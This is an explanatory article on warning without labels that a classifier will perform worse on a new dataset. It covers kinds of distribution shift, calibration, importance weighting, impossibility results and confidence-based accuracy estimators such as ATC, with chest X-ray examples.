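# Warning without labels that a model will fail on a new dataset: confidence shift, meta-predictors and tests on hidden representations

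## What is dataset-model mismatch, and what can be observed without labels?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, trained on examples labelled with the right answer. Before release, its developers measure how often it is right on labelled examples that they held back from training. That figure holds for later data only as long as the later data resemble the earlier data. A dataset-model mismatch is a difference between the two that lowers the performance of that particular model. Developers can check for one by labelling some of the new data and counting the errors, but in many uses labels arrive after a long delay or never, as Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. Several kinds of method are therefore designed to warn of a drop in performance from the unlabelled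 data alone.

Chest radiographs are a well-documented example of dataset-model mismatch. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States and tested it on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a radiograph with pneumonia receives a higher score than one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. They could measure this drop because they had labels for both hospitals. A hospital that installs such a model normally has images but no labels, and good labels are slow to make. For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph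 classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a test set from Hanoi in which each label was the consensus of five radiologists.

The labelled films from hospital A are the source data, drawn from the distribution on which the developers trained and validated the model. The unlabelled films from hospital B are the target data. A label-free method uses no ground-truth labels from the target data, though it may need labels from the source data or other datasets.

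Not every difference between hospitals is a mismatch. Designers often build a model to ignore certain changes, for instance by training it on shifted or distorted copies of each image. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) stress in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that such changes need not be harmful. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model, although the choice of architecture can matter less than expected. In the chest X-ray comparisons of *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture.

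Whether a mismatch is harmful also depends on how performance is measured. One of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues moved from NIH to Stanford data still separated X-rays with oedema (fluid in the lungs) from those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the decision threshold carried over from the NIH data, it flagged only 0.8% of the oedema cases, down from 42.4%. Anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed this drop. Most label-free methods focus on accuracy, the share of correct answers.

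### How hospital B can differ

The joint distribution of an image X and its label Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) or as P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, patients at hospital B were 63 years old on average, against 47 at hospital A. If a given image indicates pneumonia with the same probability at both hospitals, and B just has more images of older chests, only P(X) has changed. Many authors also count a change of scanner as covariate shift, but *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) puts it in a separate class, acquisition shift, because the same anatomy now produces a different image. A given pattern of pixels may then no longer indicate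 pneumonia with the same probability as before.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of images within each class stays fixed. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the films from hospital A and 34.2% of those from hospital B. If a certain shadow is ten times as frequent among patients with pneumonia as among the rest, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a film with that shadow shows pneumonia is about 11% at hospital A and about 84% at hospital B. A model that has correctly learned the 11% probability will still give it at hospital B, where it is far too low.

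Concept shift means that the probability of a label given the input changes. Label shift usually fits this definition too, as the shadow example shows, but researchers mostly reserve the term for cases where the link between image and label has itself changed. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that have different annotation policies, or where trainees annotate instead of senior radiologists. The pneumonia data could contain such a shift because the two hospitals used different labelling systems, which can give the same film different labels. At hospital A, a program with handwritten rules extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, while at hospital B the labels came from a statistical model fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports.

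In practice, moving a model between hospitals involves all of these kinds of shift at once. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from both A and B, so the images certainly differed. This result does not show which kind of shift was present, or how much of it did harm.

### Confidence, calibration and temperature

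For each image, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With a logit of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model answers with the most probable class, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that class, here 0.88.

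A confidence of 0.88 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 and should get 80 of them right. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of correct predictions among those with confidence p must be p. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. The result depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*.

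Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits above become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73; with T = 0.5, it rises to 0.98. Developers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a held-out source sample. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

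The networks that Guo and colleagues examined were mostly overconfident and needed a T above 1. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image models are often underconfident on source data, so the direction of the correction has to be measured for each model.

A model is calibrated only with respect to a particular data distribution. The pneumonia network could be perfectly calibrated at hospital A and miscalibrated at hospital B solely because the prevalence changed. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, explains that developers fit T once, on clean data, so the fit contains no information about a later shift. This matters for every method that estimates accuracy from confidence, because developers tuned that confidence at hospital A.

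### Hidden representations

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers, its activations, into another. The vector at an intermediate layer is the image's hidden representation at that layer. Zech and colleagues added a layer of 15 numbers just before the output of the pneumonia network so that they could extract a compact summary of each image, which starts as 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000.

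The layer before the output is the usual place to compare datasets. Its vectors are much shorter than the raw image, so a comparison needs fewer images. It also holds everything that the model's answer depends on, because the output is only a weighted sum of its activations followed by a softmax or a similar function. If these vectors have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model's answers have the same distribution too. (Its accuracy may still differ, since accuracy depends on the labels as well.)

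Training pushes this layer to keep what helps with the task and discard the rest, so a change in, say, the share of women among the patients may barely show. For that reason, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, also compare images through a separate network trained without labels. This loss of information is a problem for anyone who wants to detect every change in the patients, but those who want to know whether this model will fail may prefer to have irrelevant changes filtered out. No such summary is complete, because different distributions of images can produce the same summary, as Ginsberg and colleagues remark.

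### What hospital B can see

Without labels, hospital B can still examine the inputs, the hidden representations, the output probabilities and the model's disagreement with other models.

The inputs are the images and any accompanying records, such as age or scanner type. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which uses these inputs to give more weight to labelled source cases that resemble the target data. Performance on the reweighted source sample then serves as an estimate of performance on the target. The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. The common tool for hidden representations is a divergence, a number that measures how far apart two distributions are.

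The output probabilities for a whole dataset form a table with one row per image and one column per class. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this table to measure how confident the individual predictions are and how evenly they spread over the classes. A model that confidently puts nearly every image in one class may be failing on the new data, but it may also be right if hospital B has few cases from the other classes.

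Measuring disagreement requires at least one more model. The simplest method is to train a second network on the same source data with different random settings and count how often the two differ on the target. Ginsberg and colleagues instead train new classifiers to classify the source data correctly while contradicting the original model as often as possible on the target. If this is easy, the training data did not determine the answers on the target, so the original model's predictions there have little support.

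All four signals depend on the images and on models, not on the true labels at hospital B. If hospital B changed only its definition of pneumonia, making it stricter, its films would look the same and every quantity above would keep its value, but the model's accuracy would change. A label-free warning therefore always relies on some assumption about the kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

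### Estimates, alarms and scores for single inputs

Researchers use these signals to produce three kinds of output that are easy to confuse. An accuracy estimate predicts how much of a whole dataset the model will get right, such as 81% of the films from hospital B. An alarm gives a yes-or-no answer for a whole dataset, with a stated rate of false alarms. An out-of-distribution score measures how different a single input, such as one image, is from the training data.

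Out-of-distribution detection is used to catch inputs such as a photograph of a foot sent to a chest X-ray model, or a disease absent from training. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes like these appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same. A related type of method scores whether a single decision is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps of the image regions behind a decision could be used for this.

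Neither kind of single-input score is enough to tell whether a model will fail on a dataset. Under pure label shift, each image from hospital B could have come from hospital A, and only the proportions of the classes differ. A few unusual images also need not lower average accuracy much. Single-input scores can still be used to compute a dataset-level measure, such as the share of inputs beyond some threshold.

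Researchers judge accuracy estimates by their estimation error, the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. They average this error over many target datasets whose labels they have but withhold from the method. If the estimates for three hospitals are 81, 74 and 90% and the true values are 78, 80 and 89%, the errors are 3, 6 and 1 points and the mean is 3.3. The mean doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, although an estimate that is too high is usually more dangerous, and it can obscure a rare large error among many small ones. The error also depends on sample size. If a model is right 80% of the time at a hospital, its accuracy on random batches of 200 films will vary with a standard deviation of nearly three points, so even a perfect estimate for the hospital would miss the accuracy on single batches by about that much.

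Deciding when to raise an alarm starts with choosing how much extra error to tolerate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) defines a shift as harmless if the average error in use stays below the source error plus a tolerance. With a source error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the test should raise an alarm once the average error passes 15%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless datasets on which the test raises a warning, and power is the share of harmful shifts that it detects. Making the test more sensitive raises both. Power also grows with the number of target inputs and the size of the shift, so a reported power means little without those two numbers.

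A published false alarm rate may count only alarms on datasets with no shift, or it may also count alarms on shifted datasets where the model still works well. Many alarms are two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their guaranteed false alarm rate, typically 5%, applies only when there is no shift at all. If hospital B has a new scanner that the model handles well, a good two-sample test will correctly detect the shift, but it will be a false alarm about the model failing.

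The guarantee also usually covers only a single test. A hospital that ran an independent 5% test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changed. Amoukou and colleagues therefore limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of use.

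## Can accuracy on a new dataset be known without labels?

No, unless one assumes something about how the target differs from the source. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

### One dataset, two accuracies

Suppose a model uses only whether a chest film shows an opacity, a white patch on the lung. Let x = 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let y = 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. At hospital A, half of the patients have pneumonia. Opacities appear in 90% of the films with pneumonia and 30% of those without. The model predicts pneumonia when, and only when, the film shows an opacity, so it is right for 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 70% of the others. Its source accuracy is therefore 80%.

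At hospital A, 60% of films show an opacity, and at hospital B 78% do. Since B has no labels, the 78% is all it can learn from its films, however many it collects.

If the change is a covariate shift, an opacity means the same at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, 75% of A's patients with an opacity have pneumonia, and 87.5% of those without one do not. The accuracy at B is then

0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

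If it is a label shift, opacities still appear in 90% of films with pneumonia and 30% of the rest, but the share q of patients with pneumonia has changed. It has to satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, so q = 0.8, and the accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

Accuracy has therefore either fallen by 2.25 points or risen by 6, and the films and the model's answers, confidences and hidden representations are the same in both cases. If the hospital tolerates a loss of 2 points, it needs an alarm under covariate shift but not under label shift, and every label-free test will give the same result in both. An estimate halfway between, 81.9%, would be off by 4.1 points either way. With no restriction on the shift, the accuracy at B could be anything from 0 to 100%, since the films are consistent even with every patient with an opacity being healthy and every other patient being ill.

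### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given the input in the target, is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if knowing the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the target input distribution p_t(x) exactly, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible value for it.

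One direction holds because p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) together determine the whole target distribution, and therefore the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two different conditionals, p and p′, both fit everything known. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under p than under p′, and 1 wherever it is less probable, is wrong more often under p on each of these inputs. Its error rates under p and p′ differ by the average of |p(y=1|x) − p′(y=1|x)| over the target inputs, which is greater than zero, so its accuracy is not identifiable. In the hospital example, pneumonia is more probable under label shift than under covariate shift for both kinds of film. The classifier built this way therefore always predicts "no pneumonia", which is wrong for 61.25% of patients under covariate shift and 80% under label shift.

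Anyone who could work out every classifier's accuracy on the target would therefore know enough to build the best possible classifier for it. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that best classifier.

The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers, so a particular one can be an exception. If opacities appeared in 10% of the films without pneumonia instead of 30%, the model would be right 90% of the time under both covariate shift and label shift, whatever the share of opacities at B. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and state that the errors under the two shifts differ for every classifier, but a sign error in their derivation hides such exceptions. Other shifts, such as a change in what an opacity means, would still alter the model's accuracy.

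No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift, because a method gives one answer for a given set of inputs, and the same inputs can come with different accuracies. This is true even when one knows that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, but not which. Garg and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence, which counts how many target inputs exceed a confidence threshold set on source data.

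Many real shifts change inputs and labels together, and researchers sometimes fit a flexible family of such joint shifts to the target inputs. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different members of such a family can produce identical input distributions. A penalty term in the fitting procedure, rather than the data, then determines which of them is chosen.

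### Recovering accuracy by importance weighting

If hospital B assumes either covariate shift or label shift, it can calculate its accuracy from hospital A's labelled films by importance weighting. The exact weight of a film is p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y), which hospital B can't compute without target labels. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels and the weight becomes p_t(x) / p_s(x). Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels instead, which leaves p_t(y) / p_s(y).

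| Film | Model | Share at A | Weight, covariate shift | Share at B | Weight, label shift | Share at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity, pneumonia | right | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.585 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Opacity, no pneumonia | wrong | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.195 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| No opacity, pneumonia | wrong | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0275 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| No opacity, no pneumonia | right | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1925 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

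Adding the rows where the model is right gives 77.75% under covariate shift and 86% under label shift, as before.

The label-shift weights require the share of pneumonia at B, which the hospital doesn't observe but can get by solving the equation for q. This works only because opacities are more common in one class than in the other. With more classes, the input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) loosens the label-shift assumption by letting class frequencies change by different amounts in different groups of people. Accuracy remains identifiable if the inputs keep their distribution within each class of each group.

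Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the example, label shift requires the share of opacities at B to lie between 30% and 90%. If it were 95%, the equation would give q = 1.08, which is impossible. Covariate shift can't be checked this way, because it is compatible with any mixture of the inputs that occur at A.

Importance weighting fails where the target contains inputs that the source never had, because p_s(x) is then zero and there are no source films to give more weight to. Suppose 10% of B's films show a pacemaker, none of A's did, and the other 90% are as before. Under covariate shift, weighting gives an accuracy of 77.75% on the familiar films and no estimate for the rest, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, a range as wide as the share of unfamiliar inputs. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error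 via Optimal Transport* that a fixed P(y|x) is of little use for an x outside the training distribution. The matching condition for label shift is that every class in the target also occurs in the source.

Real images make this worse because hardly any two films have the same pixels, so the ratio p_t(x) / p_s(x) has to be estimated. A common method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into ratios. But the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize the hospital was almost never wrong. A network that accurate would give nearly all of A's films weights close to zero, and a handful of unusual films would determine the estimate. To avoid this problem, Garg and colleagues describe replacing x with a summary h(x) that keeps all the information about the label. Weighting then works if P(y|h(x)) is the same in both datasets and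 every summary found in the target also occurs in the source. A hidden representation might serve as the summary, but the hospital would need target labels to confirm that P(y|h(x)) has not changed.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

In pure concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. Suppose 60% of B's films show an opacity, as at A, but only half of those patients have pneumonia, because another disease that causes opacities is common there. Patients without an opacity have pneumonia at the same rate as at A. The model's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 65%, down from 80%.

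As with the stricter definition of pneumonia, nothing hospital B can compute from its films will change. An alarm will go off exactly as often as on unshifted data, so its power equals its false alarm rate.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this case on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. It used four label-free monitors, which tracked the input features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. Artificial changes to the features moved an index of feature drift by up to 1.84, where companies often treat 0.2 as an alarm level. Artificial changes to the labels alone left all four monitors exactly unchanged in every time window. This follows by definition because the monitors don't use labels, so the experiment checks the software more than it tests the theory.

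*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that when a concept shift coincides with a change in the inputs, a detector can react to the change in the inputs. The size of its reaction may still not match the loss of accuracy, because the detector cannot detect the part of the loss caused by the new relation between inputs and labels.

### Related impossibility results

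Garg and colleagues' result has an older counterpart in domain adaptation, which aims to train a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might make this possible: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of a single classifier with low error on both datasets. They proved that covariate shift plus either one of the others is not enough. An earlier result had shown that the other two together are enough without covariate shift.

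The simplest construction puts the source inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and the target inputs at the even multiples. A classifier that splits the line at a threshold can barely tell the two sets apart, but no point occurs in both, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. Every target point could have label 1 in one world and label 0 in another. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, and any classifier's error rates in the two add up to 100%. In at least one world, the learner therefore has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the target points. Accuracy can't be reliably estimated from this data either, because a classifier with 90% accuracy in one world has 10% in the other.

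Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting depends heavily on covariate shift even when the inputs overlap. In one version of their example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The classifier must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which gives 90% accuracy and puts all the errors above 0.9. The target inputs all lie above 0.9. If they follow the source labelling, the classifier's target accuracy is 0%, and importance weighting correctly estimates this. If the target labels are reversed, the accuracy is 100%, but the estimate is still 0%. Ben-David and colleagues used this pair to show that training on reweighted data can make a classifier much better or much worse on the target, and that the available data can't be used to predict which.

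*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about physical systems such as power grids, rather than classifiers, that also applies to tests on hidden representations. The task is to use recordings of a system under baseline conditions to tell, from new conditions alone, such as changed loads, whether it will become unstable in more than a share α of cases. The system itself stays the same, so this is the counterpart of covariate shift. No test can settle the question if more than a share α of the new conditions lies outside the baseline range. For example, if α is 10% and 15% of the new conditions are of a kind never recorded, one possible system is stable everywhere and another fails in exactly that 15%, but both would have produced the same recordings. A test that raises a false alarm on the safe system 5% of the time will therefore catch the unsafe one only 5%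 of the time.

Zheng and colleagues get around this with an assumption like label shift, applied to the hidden representation. They assume that the distributions of representations for stable cases (R₀) and unstable cases (R₁) stay the same, and only the proportions of the two kinds of case change. The new data then follow the mixture (1 − p)R₀ + pR₁, where p is the share of unstable cases, and a test can check whether p exceeds α. Even if the distributions within the classes drift, the test still recognizes an unsafe system, given unlimited data, as long as the drift is smaller than (p − α) times the distance between R₀ and R₁. However, they created the shifts in their power-grid benchmark by changing the proportion of unstable cases, which made the assumption true by construction, so the results are not evidence that it holds on a real grid.

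The source data and target inputs also do not determine how badly such an assumption fails. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about the further assumptions needed for stronger guarantees on prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability for every class.

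### Are real shifts arbitrary?

Researchers who build accuracy estimators mostly accept these theorems and reply that real shifts are not arbitrary. The impossibility proofs choose the labels, or the classifier, so as to make the method fail. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that nature doesn't choose labels in response to the model. Consider all reasonably simple labelling rules that fit the source labels. If the model would have a low error on the target under every one of them, they argue, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. (They derive an error bound from this idea by measuring disagreement with other classifiers.)

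This argument is about what is probable, and its strength depends on the kind of shift. Rosenfeld and Garg write that anyone who uses an estimator because it did well in past experiments implicitly assumes that the conditions that made it succeed will also hold for future shifts. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that class frequencies in the target are close to those in the source, which they consider true of most natural shifts. That assumption would have failed badly for the pneumonia model, because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other.

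The reply therefore needs evidence that shifts of the relevant kind follow a pattern, and this evidence has to come from cases where both datasets have labels. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides the most direct support. It analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, it predicted the result at one site from its participants' characteristics, such as age and education, and the full data from the other site. Prediction intervals that assumed covariate shift, meaning that only the participants' characteristics changed, missed the true result too often, so the relation between characteristics and outcomes also changed. But on a suitably standardized scale, the change in this relation was often no larger than the change in the characteristics. Intervals that used this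 pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals.

If the same held for classifiers, a small visible shift would be some reassurance about the hidden one. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings like theirs, where every site tried to follow the same protocol and the differences came from many small accidents. They say the pattern may fail if, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A hospital with its own referral patterns and labelling rules may be closer to that case than to a replication.

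Evidence from tables of census and traffic data is less encouraging. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found 169 pairs of source and target datasets, mostly from different places, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a change in P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. A model that predicted whether people in California earned over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. The loss shrank to 2.1 points when Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well people spoke English, so much of the apparent change in P(y|x) had come from leaving that variable out of the inputs.

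They expect strong concept shift to be rarer in images and text, because people usually assign those labels by looking at the input. This conjecture fits photographs of animals better than chest X-rays whose labels come from each hospital's written reports. Still, developers can ask whether the inputs in a new dataset contain nearly everything that determines the label. Knowing how the data arise also helps. Covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the label, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In a chest X-ray the disease causes the image, which favours assuming label shift, provided that the scanners and the patients within each class are alike across datasets.

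A hospital group that has already moved a model several times can test the assumption of covariate shift on those earlier moves by labelling a sample from each. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a measured drop in performance into a part due to the inputs and a part due to P(y|x). The method compares the model's error at the same inputs in the source and the target, averaged over a distribution of inputs that both share. If the part due to P(y|x) is small in every earlier move, the group has some reason to assume covariate shift for the next, similar one. The comparison covers only inputs found in both datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined for other inputs.

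## What does a change in a model's confidence say about its accuracy?

If a model is less confident at hospital B than at hospital A, it is probably also wrong more often there. Estimating its accuracy from that fall in confidence requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest estimators take a relation that held on the source data and apply it unchanged to the target data.

### Three estimators

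Suppose a model has an accuracy of A_s = 90% on source images, and its average confidence is C_s = 93% on source images and C_t = 85% on target images. Let c(x) be its confidence on input x.

The most direct estimator, average confidence, treats confidence as if it were accuracy:

estimate = C_t = (1/n) Σ c(x_i), summed over the n target inputs.

For the invented model this gives 85%. But the same rule would have given 93% on the source, where the true figure was 90%. The difference of confidences, or DoC, avoids that error by starting from the source accuracy and subtracting the fall in average confidence:

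estimate = A_s − (C_s − C_t) = 90% − (93% − 85%) = 82%.

(Some researchers fit a regression from the confidence shift to accuracy instead of subtracting it one for one.)

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, counts inputs instead of averaging over them. It sets a threshold t so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error, here 10%, and then applies the same threshold to the target:

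share of source inputs with c(x) < t = 1 − A_s

estimate = share of target inputs with c(x) ≥ t.

If 24% of the target images fall below the threshold, ATC's accuracy estimate is 76%. A hospital that had decided to stop using the model below 80% accuracy would stop if it relied on ATC, but not if it relied on either of the other estimators. Each estimator is exactly right under a different condition.

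| Estimator | Estimate | Exactly right if |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | average confidence on the target equals accuracy there |
| DoC | 82% | the model is overconfident by the same amount on source and target |
| ATC | 76% | the target has as many right answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it |

ATC estimates the number of errors by counting every answer below a confidence threshold, whether right or wrong. This count matches the true number of errors when there are as many right answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it, so ATC can be accurate even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

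ATC can use scores other than the top probability. Garg and colleagues got their best results with negative entropy, Σ p_k log p_k, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but the second has higher entropy and so counts as less certain.

Average confidence has the clearest theory. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the target, its average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy and converges to it as the sample grows. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) extends this to two-class models with imperfect calibration. If the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies on the target by α on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most α. The error can be much smaller, because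 overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. A hospital can't use either result to check whether its model is calibrated on the target, because that requires labels.

### How well ATC did in experiments

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on image and text classifiers, mostly standard networks of the time, after temperature-scaling each model on source data. The table gives the estimation error in points, with the entropy version of ATC. The first row is for new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other rows are for four datasets built from ImageNet. Each class in these datasets covers several kinds of thing, and the target data contains kinds that were absent from training. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others.

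| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Entity-13, new kinds | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30, new kinds | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, but its error of 11 to 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to use a model. When the target data contained the same kinds of thing as the training data, ATC's error on these four datasets was 4 to 10 points. Temperature scaling usually helped. On the natural ImageNet shifts, it cut average confidence's error from 18.1 to 6.0 points and ATC's from 2.1 to 0.8, but on artificially corrupted ImageNet images it raised ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9.

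Later comparisons have been less favourable to ATC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, again found a small error on natural ImageNet shifts, 1.5 points. But on natural variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ATC's error was 12.7 points, compared with 2.9 in the original experiments. On handwritten digits, ATC's error was 13.8 points and that of average confidence only 2.0, whereas Garg and colleagues had found 3.5 and 14.8. The two groups used different networks for the digits, and the later one also included networks saved at several stages of training, so an estimator's accuracy with one network may be a poor guide to its accuracy with another.

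Kivimäki and colleagues reached a similar view using synthetic data, which let them control the covariate shift exactly. In the version published in 2025, average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases with two-class models, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

### A toy problem in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues explain ATC's success with a toy problem, illustrated here with invented numbers. Each chest film has two features, x₁ and x₂. The first is a real sign of disease, with values spread evenly from 1 to 5 in patients with pneumonia and from −5 to −1 in everyone else. The second is a spurious feature, such as whether the film came from a portable scanner, and is either 1 or −1. At hospital A, x₂ matches the diagnosis for 80% of films. A classifier that used only x₁ would never be wrong, but suppose training has produced one that predicts pneumonia if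 x₁ + 3x₂ is positive and is more confident the further this sum is from zero.

For films where x₂ matches the diagnosis, the sum is on the correct side of zero and at least 4 away from it, so the model is right and confident. For the 20% where x₂ is misleading, the sum lies between −2 and 2, and the model is right only if x₁ is more than 3 away from zero, which happens half the time. The error at hospital A is therefore 10%. ATC must set its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero to put 10% of films below it, because half of the misleading films are closer than that and none of the others are.

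At hospital B, x₂ is misleading for 60% of films. The error rises to 30%, and so does the share of films closer to zero than 1, so ATC correctly estimates the accuracy at 70%. If the model computes its confidence with the usual softmax, average confidence gives 83% and DoC gives 79%. ATC is exact here because the shift changes only the proportions of two kinds of film, and within each kind, as many films fall below the threshold as the model gets wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC converges to the true accuracy in this setting for any classifier that gives x₁ a positive weight.

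Now suppose that x₂ is misleading for 20% of films at hospital B, as at A, but the real sign is weaker, with values only from 1 to 3 in patients with pneumonia and from −3 to −1 in the others. The model gets every misleading film wrong, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. But only half of those films are within 1 of zero, so ATC still gives 90%. Average confidence falls only from 94.0% to 93.7%. Garg and colleagues identify a narrower range for the real sign as a change that makes ATC overestimate accuracy. With these numbers, that happens only when the top of the range falls below 4.

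### Confident and wrong

In that last case, the model made twice as many errors but its confidence barely fell. The main objection to estimating accuracy from confidence is that the same model produces both the errors and the confidence used to estimate them. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that a shift can amplify a model's biases, so that its confidence stops tracking its accuracy when the estimate matters most.

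A model's accuracy can fall while its confidence stays the same, even under pure covariate shift and with a model that is perfectly calibrated at hospital A. Suppose the model has a confidence of 80% on every film. At hospital A, two thirds of the patients are under 60, and the model is right for 90% of them and 60% of the older patients, so its overall accuracy is 80%. At hospital B the proportions are reversed, so its accuracy is 70%. Its confidence is still 80% on every film, so an estimator that uses only confidence cannot detect the drop.

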